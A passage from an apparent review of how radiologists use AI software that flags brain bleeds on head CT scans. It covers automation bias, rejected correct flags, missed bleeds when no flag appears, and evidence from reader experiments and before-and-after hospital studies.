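| Correctly | 31% | Recommends a repeat scan |
| Gives the flag too little weight | 17% | Ignores the flag |
| Treats the flag as independent of her reading | 77% | Reports a bleed |
| Makes both mistakes | 26% | Recommends a repeat scan |

(The second and fourth rows use the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated.)

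In this case she makes the right decision only by luck, because the two mistakes nearly cancel. If the software flagged every line like this one, whether or not it was blood, the flag would be worthless and she should stay at 10%. She would still go up to 26% and recommend a scan the patient didn't need. If the software had instead picked up something she hadn't taken into account, the flag would have its full strength of 30 and she should go up to 77%. She would again stop at 26% and fail to report a probable bleed.

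By this account, radiologists respond too strongly to a flag that repeats what they already know and too weakly to one that adds something new. If the same happens with head CTs, they will tend to underweight the software's flags most when it catches a bleed they overlooked, which is when it could help the patient most.

### How well the explanation holds up

The evidence for the two mistakes comes from 68 of the radiologists, who assessed the same patients both with and without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of the model. The version in which radiologists treat the AI as independent fit best, with a misfit score of 3.25, compared with 32.22 and 29.27 for the two that allow for the overlap. They also showed mathematically that giving the AI too little weight can't make a radiologist's decisions worse than they would have been without it, because she still moves in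 the right direction, only not far enough. They therefore also needed the second mistake, treating the AI as independent, to explain why uncertain predictions did harm.

The researchers had registered the experiment in advance, but not the method for estimating and comparing these models. A different version of the models might fit as well or better. The weights are also averages over radiologists who varied a good deal, and 48% of them improved with the AI.

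Applying the result to head CT takes more guesswork, because the chest program gave probabilities, whereas bleed-detection software usually gives a flag or nothing. A radiologist can see that a 35% prediction is doubtful, but a flag on a barely suspicious smudge may look the same as one on an obvious bleed. She may therefore be right to give the average flag less weight than a flag on an obvious bleed deserves. None of these studies estimated the two weights for flags on head CTs.

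Agarwal and colleagues conclude that for most patients either the radiologist or the AI should decide alone, and that the radiologist should seldom see the AI's prediction. Current American rules for triage software don't let a hospital leave a head CT to the software alone. But Agarwal and colleagues also estimate that many more patients would benefit from a radiologist working with AI if radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. Training might therefore lead radiologists to accept some of the correct flags they now reject, although the experiment didn't test any training that corrected these mistakes.

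### When skepticism is reasonable

A radiologist may have good reason to reject most of the flags that contradict her. If only 6% of them are correct, she should need convincing evidence before she changes her report. She may also have good evidence that the software lacks. In the chest X-ray experiment, access to the patient's history brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion, while access to the AI did not significantly improve them. She would also have been right to dismiss the three Melbourne flags that marked expected blood after an operation, even though the blood was real.

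But even if a low share of correct flags justifies doubting each one, it doesn't justify refusing to look. In the first example, a radiologist would look again at about 17 scans for each correct flag. At one minute per scan, she would spend about 17 minutes per bleed, provided she recognized the blood. Whether that is too much time depends on how busy she is and how many of those bleeds would change a patient's treatment.

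Laboratory experiments probably make rejecting the AI look less reasonable than it is in a hospital. A participant in Gaube's experiment who got 85% of the 50 cases right on her own, and whose errors were unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on about 14 or 15 cases. The AI would be right on six of those, or 41%. If she came from a hospital where 6% of the flags that contradict the radiologist are correct, her usual level of skepticism would be too high. She might not have time to adjust over 50 cases, especially if nobody told her which answers were right.

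Whether the experiment's 20% error rate is realistic depends on which error rate it is compared with. In Geneva, the software was wrong on about 7% of all scans, because most scans were clear and it left most of those unflagged. More than a quarter of its flags were false, as were about 94% of the flags that contradicted a resident. An experiment can match one of these rates without matching the others. How often doctors in a hospital reject correct flags may depend mainly on the 94% rate, which is far from what participants would have met in the experiment.

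Participants in an experiment also don't answer the phone between cases or worry about being sued, and no patient is harmed if they are wrong. Yesil suggests that interruptions, fatigue and legal liability could worsen both under-reliance and over-reliance. Liability could also push radiologists toward accepting flags, since a lawyer could later point to a bleed that the software had marked and the radiologist had dismissed. The participants' average age was 28.5, so most of the radiologists among them were probably early in their careers and may react to advice differently from someone with 20 years of experience.

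Hospitals would also need to know which wrong advice people followed. Someone who accepts a false flag may order an unnecessary scan, but someone who accepts a wrong "no bleed" may send a patient home with a hemorrhage. Gaube and colleagues, in their abstract, and Yesil both count either error as over-reliance. For the same number of errors, over-reliance would do less harm if participants mostly accepted false flags than if they mostly accepted misses.

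Even when a study does separate the two, the result can depend on how it defines the correct answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) examined over-reliance on a program that classified images for signs of osteoarthritis. When the researchers counted the borderline grade as normal, 247 of 354 instances of over-reliance were accepted false alarms. When they counted it as disease, all 533 instances were accepted misses. Faint bleeds pose the same problem. A radiologist who dismisses a flag on a gray smudge on the falx has under-relied on the software if a reviewer decides that the smudge is blood, but was right to reject the flag if the reviewer decides that it is thick dura.

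## Does the absence of a flag make radiologists miss more?

A radiologist who rejects a correct flag finds as many bleeds as she would have without the software. But if she relaxes when no flag appears, she may miss a bleed she would have found on her own. In three experiments with mammograms and chest X-rays, readers missed many more cancers when a computer aid had missed them too. None of the head CT studies discussed here makes the same comparison, and the few counts from hospitals don't suggest a loss that large.

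### Errors of commission and errors of omission

*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. The bias can cause errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong alert, as when a radiologist reports a bleed because the software flagged a speck of calcium. It can also cause errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no alert came.

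Evidence about wrong flags may not apply to missing flags. A flag usually directs the radiologist to a spot that she can examine and dismiss, but without one she has to search the whole scan.

A miss on an unflagged scan is an error of omission only if the radiologist would have found the bleed without the software. If she would have overlooked it anyway, the missing flag did no harm, though her report looks the same in both cases.

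### Why a missing flag might matter

In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the software leaves 9,265 scans unflagged, and 50 of them contain a bleed. The chance of a bleed is therefore about 1 in 185 on an unflagged scan, compared with 1 in 20 before the radiologist knows the software's result.

When the AI doesn't flag a scan, a radiologist who expects to find nothing could search less, perhaps by scrolling faster or skipping a second look along the falx. She could also search just as carefully but require stronger evidence before she calls something blood. Eye tracking might distinguish the two, because a radiologist who searches less may never look at the bleed, whereas one who requires stronger evidence looks at it and dismisses it.

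Some of this adjustment is reasonable. Suppose she sees faint lines beside the falx on 100 scans and would estimate that 40 of them are blood. As in the earlier example, the software flags 60% of such lines when they are blood and 15% when they aren't. It leaves 16 of the 40 bleeds and 51 of the 60 harmless lines unflagged, so the chance that an unflagged line is blood falls from 40% to 24%, which is still above the 20% at which she would recommend a repeat scan.

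But if she relies on the software's overall record of missing 10% of bleeds and flagging 3% of clear scans, she will put the chance of a bleed at 6% and ignore the line. The absence of a flag is least informative for the lines she is most unsure about, because the software misses faint bleeds more often than obvious ones.

*Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs*, a chest X-ray study, describes one such miss, in which a physician correctly identified a cancer but withdrew the finding after seeing that the software had not detected it. A shorter search can't explain the change, because the physician had already found the lesion. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

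### Radiologists' own accounts

Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed radiologists in a national teleradiology practice who used version 1.0 of CINA, a bleed-detection program from Avicenna.ai that overlays its findings on the scan. Sixty-five radiologists responded, including 23 neuroradiologists.

| Statement | Agreed, out of 65 |
|---|---|
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 12 (18%) |
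| The extra time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 22 (34%) |
| The software rarely misses clinically important bleeds | 28 (43%) |
| I trust the software when it agrees with my reading | 33 (51%) |
| I trust the software when it conflicts with my first impression | 2 (3%) |
| The software makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 23 (35%) |
| I tend to scrutinize a scan less thoroughly if the software labels it negative | 4 (6%) |

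All four radiologists who said they scrutinized negative scans less were among the 42 respondents who weren't neuroradiologists, but chance could easily explain that. With only 65 answers, the true share of radiologists who scrutinize these scans less could be from 2% to 15%.

Del Gaizo and colleagues warn against treating the 6% as a measure of behavior, because radiologists may be reluctant to admit carelessness, even anonymously. They may also be unaware of it, since people are bad at remembering where they have looked. The survey item covers only scrutiny, so a radiologist who studies every image as closely as before but dismisses more faint lines could truthfully disagree with it.

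The answers about trust are more worrying. Half of the respondents trusted the software when it agreed with them, and its result matches the radiologist's when she finds no bleed and no flag appears. Respondents might therefore feel reassured by an unflagged scan even if they are wary of flags. That would make some sense, since a program can raise many false alarms and still miss few bleeds.

The false alarms may also have kept these radiologists alert. In written comments, 22 of the 65 complained about them, often blaming calcifications or image artifacts, and only 21 agreed that the software correctly identified most bleeds. Radiologists who think poorly of a program have little reason to look less carefully when it flags nothing. They might trust a more accurate program more and be more likely to overlook the few bleeds it misses, so the 6% may not apply to better software.

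Seven comments mentioned results that came late or not at all. If the result arrives after a radiologist has dictated her report, a missing flag can't have shortened her search, unless she wrongly assumed the software had already finished.

### Three experiments with missed cancers

Researchers can measure errors of omission by comparing readings of the same images with and without a computer aid, counting only the cancers that the aid missed. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) describe an early experiment of this type by Alberdi and colleagues (2004) in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. One group of readers interpreted mammograms with a computer-aided detection program, and a different group interpreted them without it. On cancers that the program had missed, readers gave the right answer 21% of the time with the program and 46% of the time without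 it. The readers with the program may have been less skilled, but only a considerable difference in skill would explain a gap this wide.

Bernstein and colleagues avoided that problem by having the same radiologists read every image in every condition. Six radiologists assessed 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. They did this in four sessions at least a month apart, the first without AI results. In the other three, they saw results that a researcher had invented, though they believed the results came from real programs. Each image carried the label "Normal" or "Abnormal", which the experimenter also read aloud. Four cancers were labeled "Normal", and eight clear images were labeled "Abnormal".

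The researchers excluded one radiologist, who had partly guessed the purpose. Without AI results, the other five missed the cancer in an estimated 2.7% of their readings of the four mislabeled cases. When the label read "Normal", they missed it in 33.0%, 26.7% and 20.7% of readings across three sessions. The sessions differed in whether the radiologists thought the hospital would keep the AI result on file, and in whether a box marked the suspicious area on "Abnormal" images. Each percentage comes from only 20 readings, so the intervals are wide, with the one for 33.0% running from 21.5% to 46.9%.

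The researchers chose which cancers the "program" would miss, so they could pick ones that were easy to see. The radiologists found nearly all of them without help, so faintness can't explain the later misses. The radiologists also hadn't simply become less willing to call an image abnormal, because they did better with AI results whenever those results were correct.

However, a "Normal" label is more explicit than the absence of a flag. Some head CT products do report negative results, such as the software in Poitiers, which reported "no findings". When a program displays only positive alerts, the radiologist has less reason to feel reassured by the absence of one, because the program may not have analyzed the scan.

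The third experiment used a real program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and displays no "Normal" label. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten breast-screening readers from the British National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it, while a camera tracked their eyes. The program had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. The median reader found 71% of those 14 (about ten) without the program and 39% (five or six) with it.

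| Experiment | Readers with and without the aid | What readers saw when the aid missed a cancer | Missed without the aid | Missed with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, 2004 | Different people | No mark on the cancer | 54% | 79% |
| Chest X-rays, 2023 | Same people | The label "Normal" | 2.7% | 20.7–33.0% |
| Mammograms, 2026 | Same people | No mark on the cancer | 29% | 61% |

Taib's result has another possible explanation. All ten readers did the unaided round first, and they may have become less inclined to recall patients in the second round for reasons unrelated to the program. They correctly dismissed 39% of the 14 clear cases that the program wrongly marked when they used the program, and 21% without it. It would be odd if the false marks caused that improvement. A general reluctance to recall patients would explain both the improvement and the drop in sensitivity, but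 it should also have lowered sensitivity for the 26 cancers that the program marked.

Or the readers may have concentrated on the marked areas and treated everything else as clear. They would then have missed unmarked cancers, but also stopped recalling patients for harmless spots that the program hadn't marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example consistent with this. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the program, but only two did with it, even though it displayed three false marks.

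If the readers did concentrate on marked areas, marks in the wrong place may have caused some of the loss. The program marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100, so it could have missed a cancer while marking something else on the same mammogram. *The message matters*, an article on how computer aids present their advice, cites earlier experiments in which people missed more cancers with an aid than without one, both when the aid failed to highlight the cancer and when it highlighted the wrong area. On a head CT, a flag on one bleed might similarly draw attention away from another.

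The eye tracking gives only limited support for reduced search effort, which is how Taib and colleagues explain the lesions that readers missed in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026). On the cancers that the program missed, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second with the program and 0.47 times without it. That is a drop of only about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. The rate also doesn't show whether readers looked at the cancer, so they may have looked at it and dismissed it.

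An eye-tracking study summarized in *Sharper Screening* (2025) found that radiologists using AI spent more time on suspicious parts of a mammogram and less on the rest of the breast. They still looked at as much of the image, and their error rates didn't change. Radiologists can therefore search differently with AI without missing more overall.

### How large a loss would cancel the benefit?

In the example of 10,000 patients, the flags help the radiologist find 12 bleeds she had missed. But the software does not flag 43 of the 475 bleeds she would find on her own. If the missing flags made her overlook 12 of those 43, or 28%, she would find no more bleeds with the software than without it.

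In the three experiments, readers using the software overlooked between 19% and 54% of the cancers that it missed and they would have found unaided. At those rates, the radiologist would overlook between 8 and 23 of the 43 bleeds, so she could find slightly more bleeds with the software than without it, or considerably fewer.

These percentages probably don't apply directly to head CT. Taib's program missed 35% of the cancers in the test, far more than the 10% of bleeds the software misses in the example. Readers who noticed so many errors might trust the program less than a radiologist trusts reliable software at work. On the other hand, no patient depended on their answers. Sánchez classes Taib's result as a signal from a single small study, and notes that experiments with so many deliberate errors can show that readers are susceptible but not how large the effect is in practice.

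The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which Sánchez reviews, found no sign that AI support made readers miss more cancers overall. About 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two readers without it. If readers with AI support had missed many more cancers, more women in that group should have been diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Some readers may still have missed cancers because the AI didn't mark them, but the cancers they found with its help would have made up for those misses.

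### Experiments with wrong answers and false marks

Two other well-known experiments demonstrate automation bias but don't test what happens when no flag appears. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues described earlier, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists after ten correct ones had established trust. A suggestion that was too low might have falsely reassured them, much as an unflagged scan could, but they always saw a specific answer.

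Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested how false marks affect radiologists' readings. Nine radiologists read 20 magnetic resonance scans of the brain's arteries with and without software that marks aneurysms. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark, and the other ten had only correct ones. Without the software, three radiologists with little experience were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of the falsely marked spots. With the marks, they were certain in only 7 of 30. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

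These are errors of commission. Every scan had a mark, so the experiment couldn't show how radiologists behave when the software marks nothing. It did find that average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with the software. Many of the radiologists assumed that a commercial product must have high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss, and some said it encouraged complacency. But faster reading isn't necessarily worse, since they found 97% of the aneurysms with the software and 88% without it.

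Experience might protect radiologists from being misled by false marks, but not from missing what the program fails to mark. False marks didn't affect the most experienced readers in Kim's study, and Taib's experienced readers dismissed more of them with the program than without it. But with the program, Taib's readers also missed many more of the cancers it hadn't marked. An experienced radiologist can tell when a vessel only looks like an aneurysm, but she has to examine it first.

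### The closest evidence from head CT

*Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (Novak, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the right comparison for head CT. Ten radiologists, 15 emergency clinicians and five radiographers each read 150 head CTs, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI program qER. If qER detected nothing, its output stated that it had analyzed the scan and found no target abnormality.

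The readers found more bleeds overall with the software. But the published comparison combines the bleeds that qER detected with those it missed, so a gain in one group could hide a loss in the other. Total sensitivity in hospital studies has the same limitation. For example, AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* reports 98.6% without AI and 98.9% with it. Gaube and colleagues' abstract also doesn't separate a wrong "no bleed" from a false alarm.

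There is a hint of such a loss in Novak's study. The software identified only 58% of bleeds within the brain tissue and 65% of those in the ventricles, and these were the two types for which readers' sensitivity did not improve. If flags raised readers' sensitivity by 8 percentage points for the 58% of brain-tissue bleeds that the software found, a fall of 11 points for the other 42% would have canceled the gain. But the flags may not have helped with either type, for example because readers already found these bleeds easily. The software may also have highlighted some of the bleeds it failed to identify but labeled them as another type, in which case readers did see a mark.

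The Poitiers figures are evidence against such an effect. Radiologists there could see qER's results before they issued their final reports. According to *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, those reports omitted only one bleed, which the software had detected, so they included all 11 that it missed. If the radiologists had missed a third of such bleeds, as in the worst of Bernstein's sessions, their chance of finding all 11 would have been about 1 in 80.

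This makes a very large effect unlikely in Poitiers but doesn't rule out a smaller one. Even with a miss rate of 20%, radiologists would find all 11 about 9% of the time. Both a resident and a senior radiologist assessed each scan before the report was final, so one could catch what the other missed. At night, the residents also wrote their preliminary reports without seeing the software's results.

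In Moscow, too, radiologists reported all 45 bleeds that the software missed. But it is unclear how many of the radiologists looked at the software's results. The experts, who saw both the radiologists' and the software's answers, may also have overlooked bleeds that both missed, which are the ones that matter here.

### Why a high miss rate on unflagged bleeds proves little

In Pedrini and colleagues' study in Geneva, residents missed 6 of the 53 bleeds that the software had missed (11%) and 6 of the other 278 (2%). Automation bias can't explain this fivefold difference, because the residents never saw the software's output. The difference probably arose because the bleeds that the software missed were fainter or harder to tell from normal structures. A hospital whose radiologists do see the flags could therefore find the same difference even if missing flags didn't make them careless.

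The same problem affects an older mammography study, *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*. Readers using a detection program were much more likely to recall women whose cancers it had marked than women whose cancers it had not. The marks may have influenced them, or the program may have marked the cancers that were easiest to see. Because every reader saw the marks, the study can't separate these explanations, and including more than its 315 cancers wouldn't have changed that.

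Adjusting for the size and type of each bleed would remove only part of the difference. Two subdural bleeds can both be 3 mm thick, but one may be easy to see while a streak artifact from the skull hides the other. The radiologist and the software may both miss the hidden one for reasons that the hospital's records don't describe.

Comparing radiologists' miss rates before and after a hospital installs the software is somewhat better, if someone later runs the same version on the earlier scans to see which bleeds it would have missed. Radiologists read those scans without the software, so their misses show how hard the bleeds were to find. But staffing, scanners or the mix of patients may also have changed between the two periods.

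Audits of disagreements can't reveal the harm either, because a bleed that a radiologist overlooks for want of a flag becomes a shared miss.

### A test that could separate the two explanations

In the simplest trial, researchers would randomly turn the software's display on for some scans and off for others, and tell the radiologist which were which. The software would analyze every scan either way. Among the bleeds the software missed, researchers would compare how many the radiologists also missed with the display on and with it off. Random assignment would make the bleeds about equally faint in both groups, so if radiologists missed more with the display on, the absence of a flag would be the likely cause.

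To find the bleeds that both the radiologist and the software missed, experts who didn't know either one's result would have to reread the unflagged scans, or at least follow up the patients. The trial would also have to be very large. If bleeds occur on 5% of scans and the software misses 10% of them, 1,000 scans contain only five bleeds that the software misses. Detecting a rise in the radiologists' miss rate from 20% to 30% would take about 290 such bleeds in each group, or nearly 120,000 scans in all.

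An experiment outside the hospital would need far fewer scans. Researchers could collect bleeds that a program had missed, mix them with clear scans and with bleeds that it had flagged correctly, and ask the same radiologists to read them all with and without the program. Half of the radiologists should start with the program and half without it, because the unaided reading always came first in Novak's, Bernstein's and Taib's experiments. The program would also need to be right often enough in the test for the radiologists to trust it as they do at work. Eye tracking could show whether the radiologists never looked at the bleeds they missed or looked and dismissed them.

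Another version would hide some correct flags at random. The Rochester audit did this, and most of the few bleeds radiologists missed were on scans with a hidden flag. Even in a larger study, that result could mean that visible flags helped, missing flags did harm, or both. Adding scans on which radiologists knew the software was off would separate these effects. If they missed more bleeds when a flag was hidden than when they knew the software was off, they must have been relying on the flag to appear. Hiding correct flags during patient care would be hard to justify unless someone else checked the scans promptly.

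Novak's team could do part of this work without collecting new readings, because they already have 30 people's answers for the same 150 scans with and without qER. They would only need to calculate sensitivity separately for the bleeds qER missed and those it found. The unaided round came first, but if sensitivity fell sharply with qER on the bleeds it missed and rose on the rest, the order of the readings would be hard to accept as the explanation.

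## Do radiologists find more bleeds when they work with the software?

In controlled experiments, readers have found more bleeds with the software than without it, and those with less training have usually improved most. Two hospitals compared their radiologists' reports before and after introducing the software, and neither found a significant change in sensitivity. But the radiologists there missed so few bleeds on their own that a real improvement could easily have gone undetected.

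### Calculated and measured gains

Researchers can estimate the combined sensitivity of a radiologist and the software in two ways. They can have radiologists read scans with the software and count the bleeds they find, or they can take the bleeds that radiologists found without it and add any others that the software flagged. The combined sensitivity of 96.0% for the first reader and Aidoc in Stockholm was calculated the second way.

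In the Poitiers study, *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, junior residents wrote their night reports without access to the software's results. The abstract can be misread on this point, because it gives their sensitivity at night as 85.7%, and as 95.2% "when AI assistance was integrated". According to the methods section, the combined figures were "obtained by crossing their individual performances". The residents had found 18 of the 21 bleeds and the software had flagged two of the other three, which makes 20 of 21, or 95.2%.

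The calculation leaves out the software's six false alarms on the 143 night scans without a bleed. The residents wrongly reported a bleed on one of those scans. The combined specificity is 99.3%, the same as the residents' own, so the researchers must have assumed that a resident would dismiss every false flag. The paper reports that overall accuracy would rise from 97.6% for the residents alone to 98.8% with the software. A resident who accepted every flag would also have reached a sensitivity of 95.2%, but her accuracy would have fallen to between 95% and 96%.

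The researchers suggest that hospitals could postpone the senior radiologist's review of trauma patients' head CTs if residents worked with AI. But no resident in the study achieved the combined result, and that result is also imprecise because it is based on only 21 bleeds. The 95% confidence interval is 65.4% to 95% for the residents alone and 77.3% to 99.2% for the combination.

### Nine readers in Korea

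Yun, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the gain directly in *Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage*. Nine doctors read 296 head CTs, 146 of which showed a bleed. They read half of the scans with the software's output and half without it. Four to five weeks later, they read all the scans again with the halves swapped, so practice and memory should not have favored either condition. The software displayed a heatmap of suspected blood and gave a probability of bleeding for each slice and for the whole scan.

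The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper. The three readers in each group all read the same 146 scans with a bleed, which gives 438 readings per group.

| Readers | Bleeds missed without the software | Bleeds missed with it | False positives without it | False positives with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians outside radiology | 32 of 438 (7.3%) | 17 (3.9%) | 40 of 450 (8.9%) | 27 (6.0%) |
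| General radiologists | 32 of 438 (7.3%) | 15 (3.4%) | 16 of 450 (3.6%) | 8 (1.8%) |
| Neuroradiologists | 10 of 438 (2.3%) | 5 (1.1%) | 11 of 450 (2.4%) | 7 (1.6%) |
| All nine | 74 of 1,314 (5.6%) | 37 (2.8%) | 67 of 1,350 (5.0%) | 42 (3.1%) |

Every group had about half as many misses with the software. The neuroradiologists' improvement was not statistically significant, but they had only ten misses without it. For all nine readers together, the gain in sensitivity was statistically significant in an analysis that accounts for the same people reading the same scans (p = 0.017).

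These results also suggest how far a calculated gain can exceed a measured one. At a threshold of 50%, the software alone missed 9 of the 146 bleeds. If its misses had been unrelated to the readers', adding its flags to their unaided findings would have left about 5 misses out of 1,314. If it had been three times as likely to miss the bleeds that readers missed, roughly the overlap in Geneva and Stockholm, about 14 would have remained. The readers who used the software missed 37. They presumably rejected some correct flags, the under-reliance that Gaube and colleagues studied, and may also have overlooked a few bleeds that they found without the software.

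Yun and colleagues illustrate the effect with two scans. One showed a little blood in the grooves of the left parietal lobe. Six of the nine readers, including one neuroradiologist, missed it on their own, but all six found it with the software. The other scan showed a faint bright area at the left front of the brain, an artifact caused by the skull. The number of readers who called it a bleed rose from three without the software to six with it.

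The software gave the real bleed a probability of 46.3% and the artifact 65.8%. A product that showed nothing below 50% would have flagged the artifact and missed the bleed. Part of the gain in this experiment may therefore depend on showing readers a heatmap and a probability even for doubtful scans, which many triage products don't do.

The software may also have performed better than it would elsewhere, because the scans came from the two hospitals that supplied its training data, though from different patients. The readers had no clinical information, unlike most radiologists at work.

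### Thirty readers in Britain

In the British experiment with qER, the ten radiologists' sensitivity for bleeds rose only from 93.9% without the software to 95.4% with it. Sensitivity across all 30 readers rose more, from 84.6% to 91.6%. If each reader counts equally in that overall figure, the 20 emergency clinicians and radiographers improved from about 80% to about 90%. For critical abnormalities, which include bleeds, skull fractures and signs of a stroke, emergency clinicians with the software were about as sensitive as radiologists without it.

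The readers also raised more false alarms. Their specificity for critical abnormalities fell from 84.5% to 78.9%, while their sensitivity rose from 82.8% to 89.8%. Novak and colleagues interpret this as a shift in threshold, with readers becoming more willing to call a scan abnormal but no better at telling abnormal scans from normal ones. They base this on the area under the curve (AUC), which did not change significantly for critical abnormalities. The AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal scan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one.

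But for bleeds alone, the AUC rose from 0.853 to 0.956, so a shift in threshold can't be the whole explanation. Among the radiologists it rose from 0.842 to 0.978, a surprisingly large change given that their sensitivity rose by only 1.5 percentage points. The AUC depends on how confident readers said they were, so the software may have changed their confidence ratings more than their decisions.

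False positives may have increased in Britain and decreased in Korea because the programs differed in specificity. At the 50% threshold, the Korean program was right on 97.3% of the scans without a bleed, more than its readers were alone, so following its advice would tend to remove false positives. qER had a specificity of only about 70% for signs of a stroke and 73% for mass effect (pressure on the brain from something that takes up space), so readers who followed it on those findings would have added false positives.

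The number of extra false alarms depends on how many of the scans are normal. In the test, 98 of the 150 scans were abnormal, and the average reader found about seven more abnormal scans but wrongly called about three more normal scans abnormal. At the same rates, if 100 of 1,000 scans were abnormal, the average reader would find about seven more abnormal scans and raise about 50 more false alarms.

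The unaided round came first, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Qure.ai, which makes qER, supported the study through a National Health Service award, and three contributors work for the company.

### Students, residents and radiographers

In *AI Efficacy as a Function of Trainee Interpreter Proficiency*, Fussell, Tang and colleagues (2024) gave medical students and residents simulated AI results for two tasks: finding bleeds on head CTs and finding blocked arteries on scans of the brain's blood vessels. The students' accuracy rose by 11 percentage points, while the residents' did not change significantly. Even with help, the students were less accurate than the simulated AI alone, and they were less likely than the residents to overrule it when it was wrong.

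Residents did improve in another experiment. In *AI assistance improves radiology resident reader performance in CT diagnosis* (D'Angelo, Ascenti and colleagues, 2026), the number of missed bleeds fell with AI from 32 to 9 for subdural bleeds, from 30 to 11 for subarachnoid bleeds, and from 37 to 20 for bleeds within the brain tissue. False positives fell from 87 to 21. But without AI, these residents missed 20.3% of the subdural bleeds, whereas the Geneva residents missed only 3.6% of all bleeds in their everyday work. Either the test scans were much harder than usual or the residents were less skilled, and in both cases there were more misses for the software to prevent than in Geneva.

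Results for radiographers, who operate the scanners, are weaker. In Japan, *Development and evaluation of a deep learning-assisted diagnostic support system* tested five of them on 100 scans, half with a bleed. The researchers compared each radiographer's AUC with and without AI for detecting any bleed and each of five types of bleed. Only 5 of the 30 comparisons showed a significant improvement. The study may have missed real improvements in the other 25, because each comparison used one person's readings of at most 50 scans with a bleed, and the researchers applied a strict significance threshold to account for the number of comparisons.

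### Before and after the software arrived

*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, is the largest of these studies of everyday use. It compared 3,716 scans from May and June 2021, read without Aidoc's software, with 6,238 scans from that autumn, read with it. Neuroradiologists and emergency radiologists read the scans, and a pop-up window alerted them when the software had flagged one.

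| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 735 (19.8%) | 1,368 (21.9%) |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| Average time to report a bleed | 147.1 minutes | 149.9 minutes |

Only the fall in specificity was statistically significant. (AuntMinnie and Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage* both give the second positive predictive value as 99.7%, which would be a rise instead of a fall.) Judging by the percentages, radiologists missed about 10 bleeds in the first period and 15 in the second. At the earlier rate, they would have missed about 19 in the second period. They therefore missed about four fewer than expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

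False positives rose from about 7 to about 35, roughly a threefold increase after adjusting for the larger number of scans. The software's false flags are a doubtful explanation, because the panel that checked the reports reread every scan on which the report and the software disagreed, but only some of the others. When a radiologist accepts a false flag, the report and the software agree, so the panel would often not have seen the scan. Many of the false positives it did identify were therefore probably on scans the software had not flagged. Instead, the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the panel may have judged borderline scans differently.

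In Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, Aidoc's Jerome Avondo objects that the software is mainly a safety net for rare cases, so nobody should expect a large improvement in accuracy over a short period. He also points out that radiologists often phone in urgent results before finishing the report, so the time of the final report is a poor measure of speed. His third objection is that Aidoc has updated the program since 2021. All three objections are reasonable, but if the benefit lies in rare cases, a company that advertises it needs a study large enough to find them.

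A smaller study at a Korean hospital also found no change. *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists' workflow* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) compared 541 scans from the 35 days before the hospital introduced a program with 415 from the weeks after. The program appears to be a later version of the one Yun tested, since both papers describe the same numbers of training images and patients. Two general radiologists read all the scans as part of their normal work, and their average daily sensitivity rounded to 100% in both periods.

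The software changed the order in which the radiologists read scans. It added a probability of bleeding to each scan on the worklist, and the radiologists then typically read a scan with a bleed first or second in the day, instead of about seventh. So they were paying attention to the results, but they would have missed almost no bleeds without the software.

### When the software was wrong

Overall rates don't show what radiologists did when the software was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging reproduces one Alabama case in which the radiologist reported a small bleed in the brain tissue of a 25-year-old man after a car accident, although the software had classified the scan as negative. A single case is little evidence of how often this happened. The panel's method would also have hidden many of the bleeds that both the radiologist and the software missed.

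Kim, Jang and colleagues looked at the software's errors separately. After its introduction, the software missed two bleeds and raised four false alarms, and the radiologists read all six scans correctly. Two neuroradiologists reread every scan in the study, so it didn't rely on disagreements between the report and the software to find errors.

The result is encouraging, particularly because the worklist marked low-probability scans in blue, which is more like labeling them "Normal" than leaving them unflagged. But the software missed only two bleeds, which is very few. If low scores had made the radiologists overlook a third of the bleeds the software missed, there would still have been a 44% chance that they found both.

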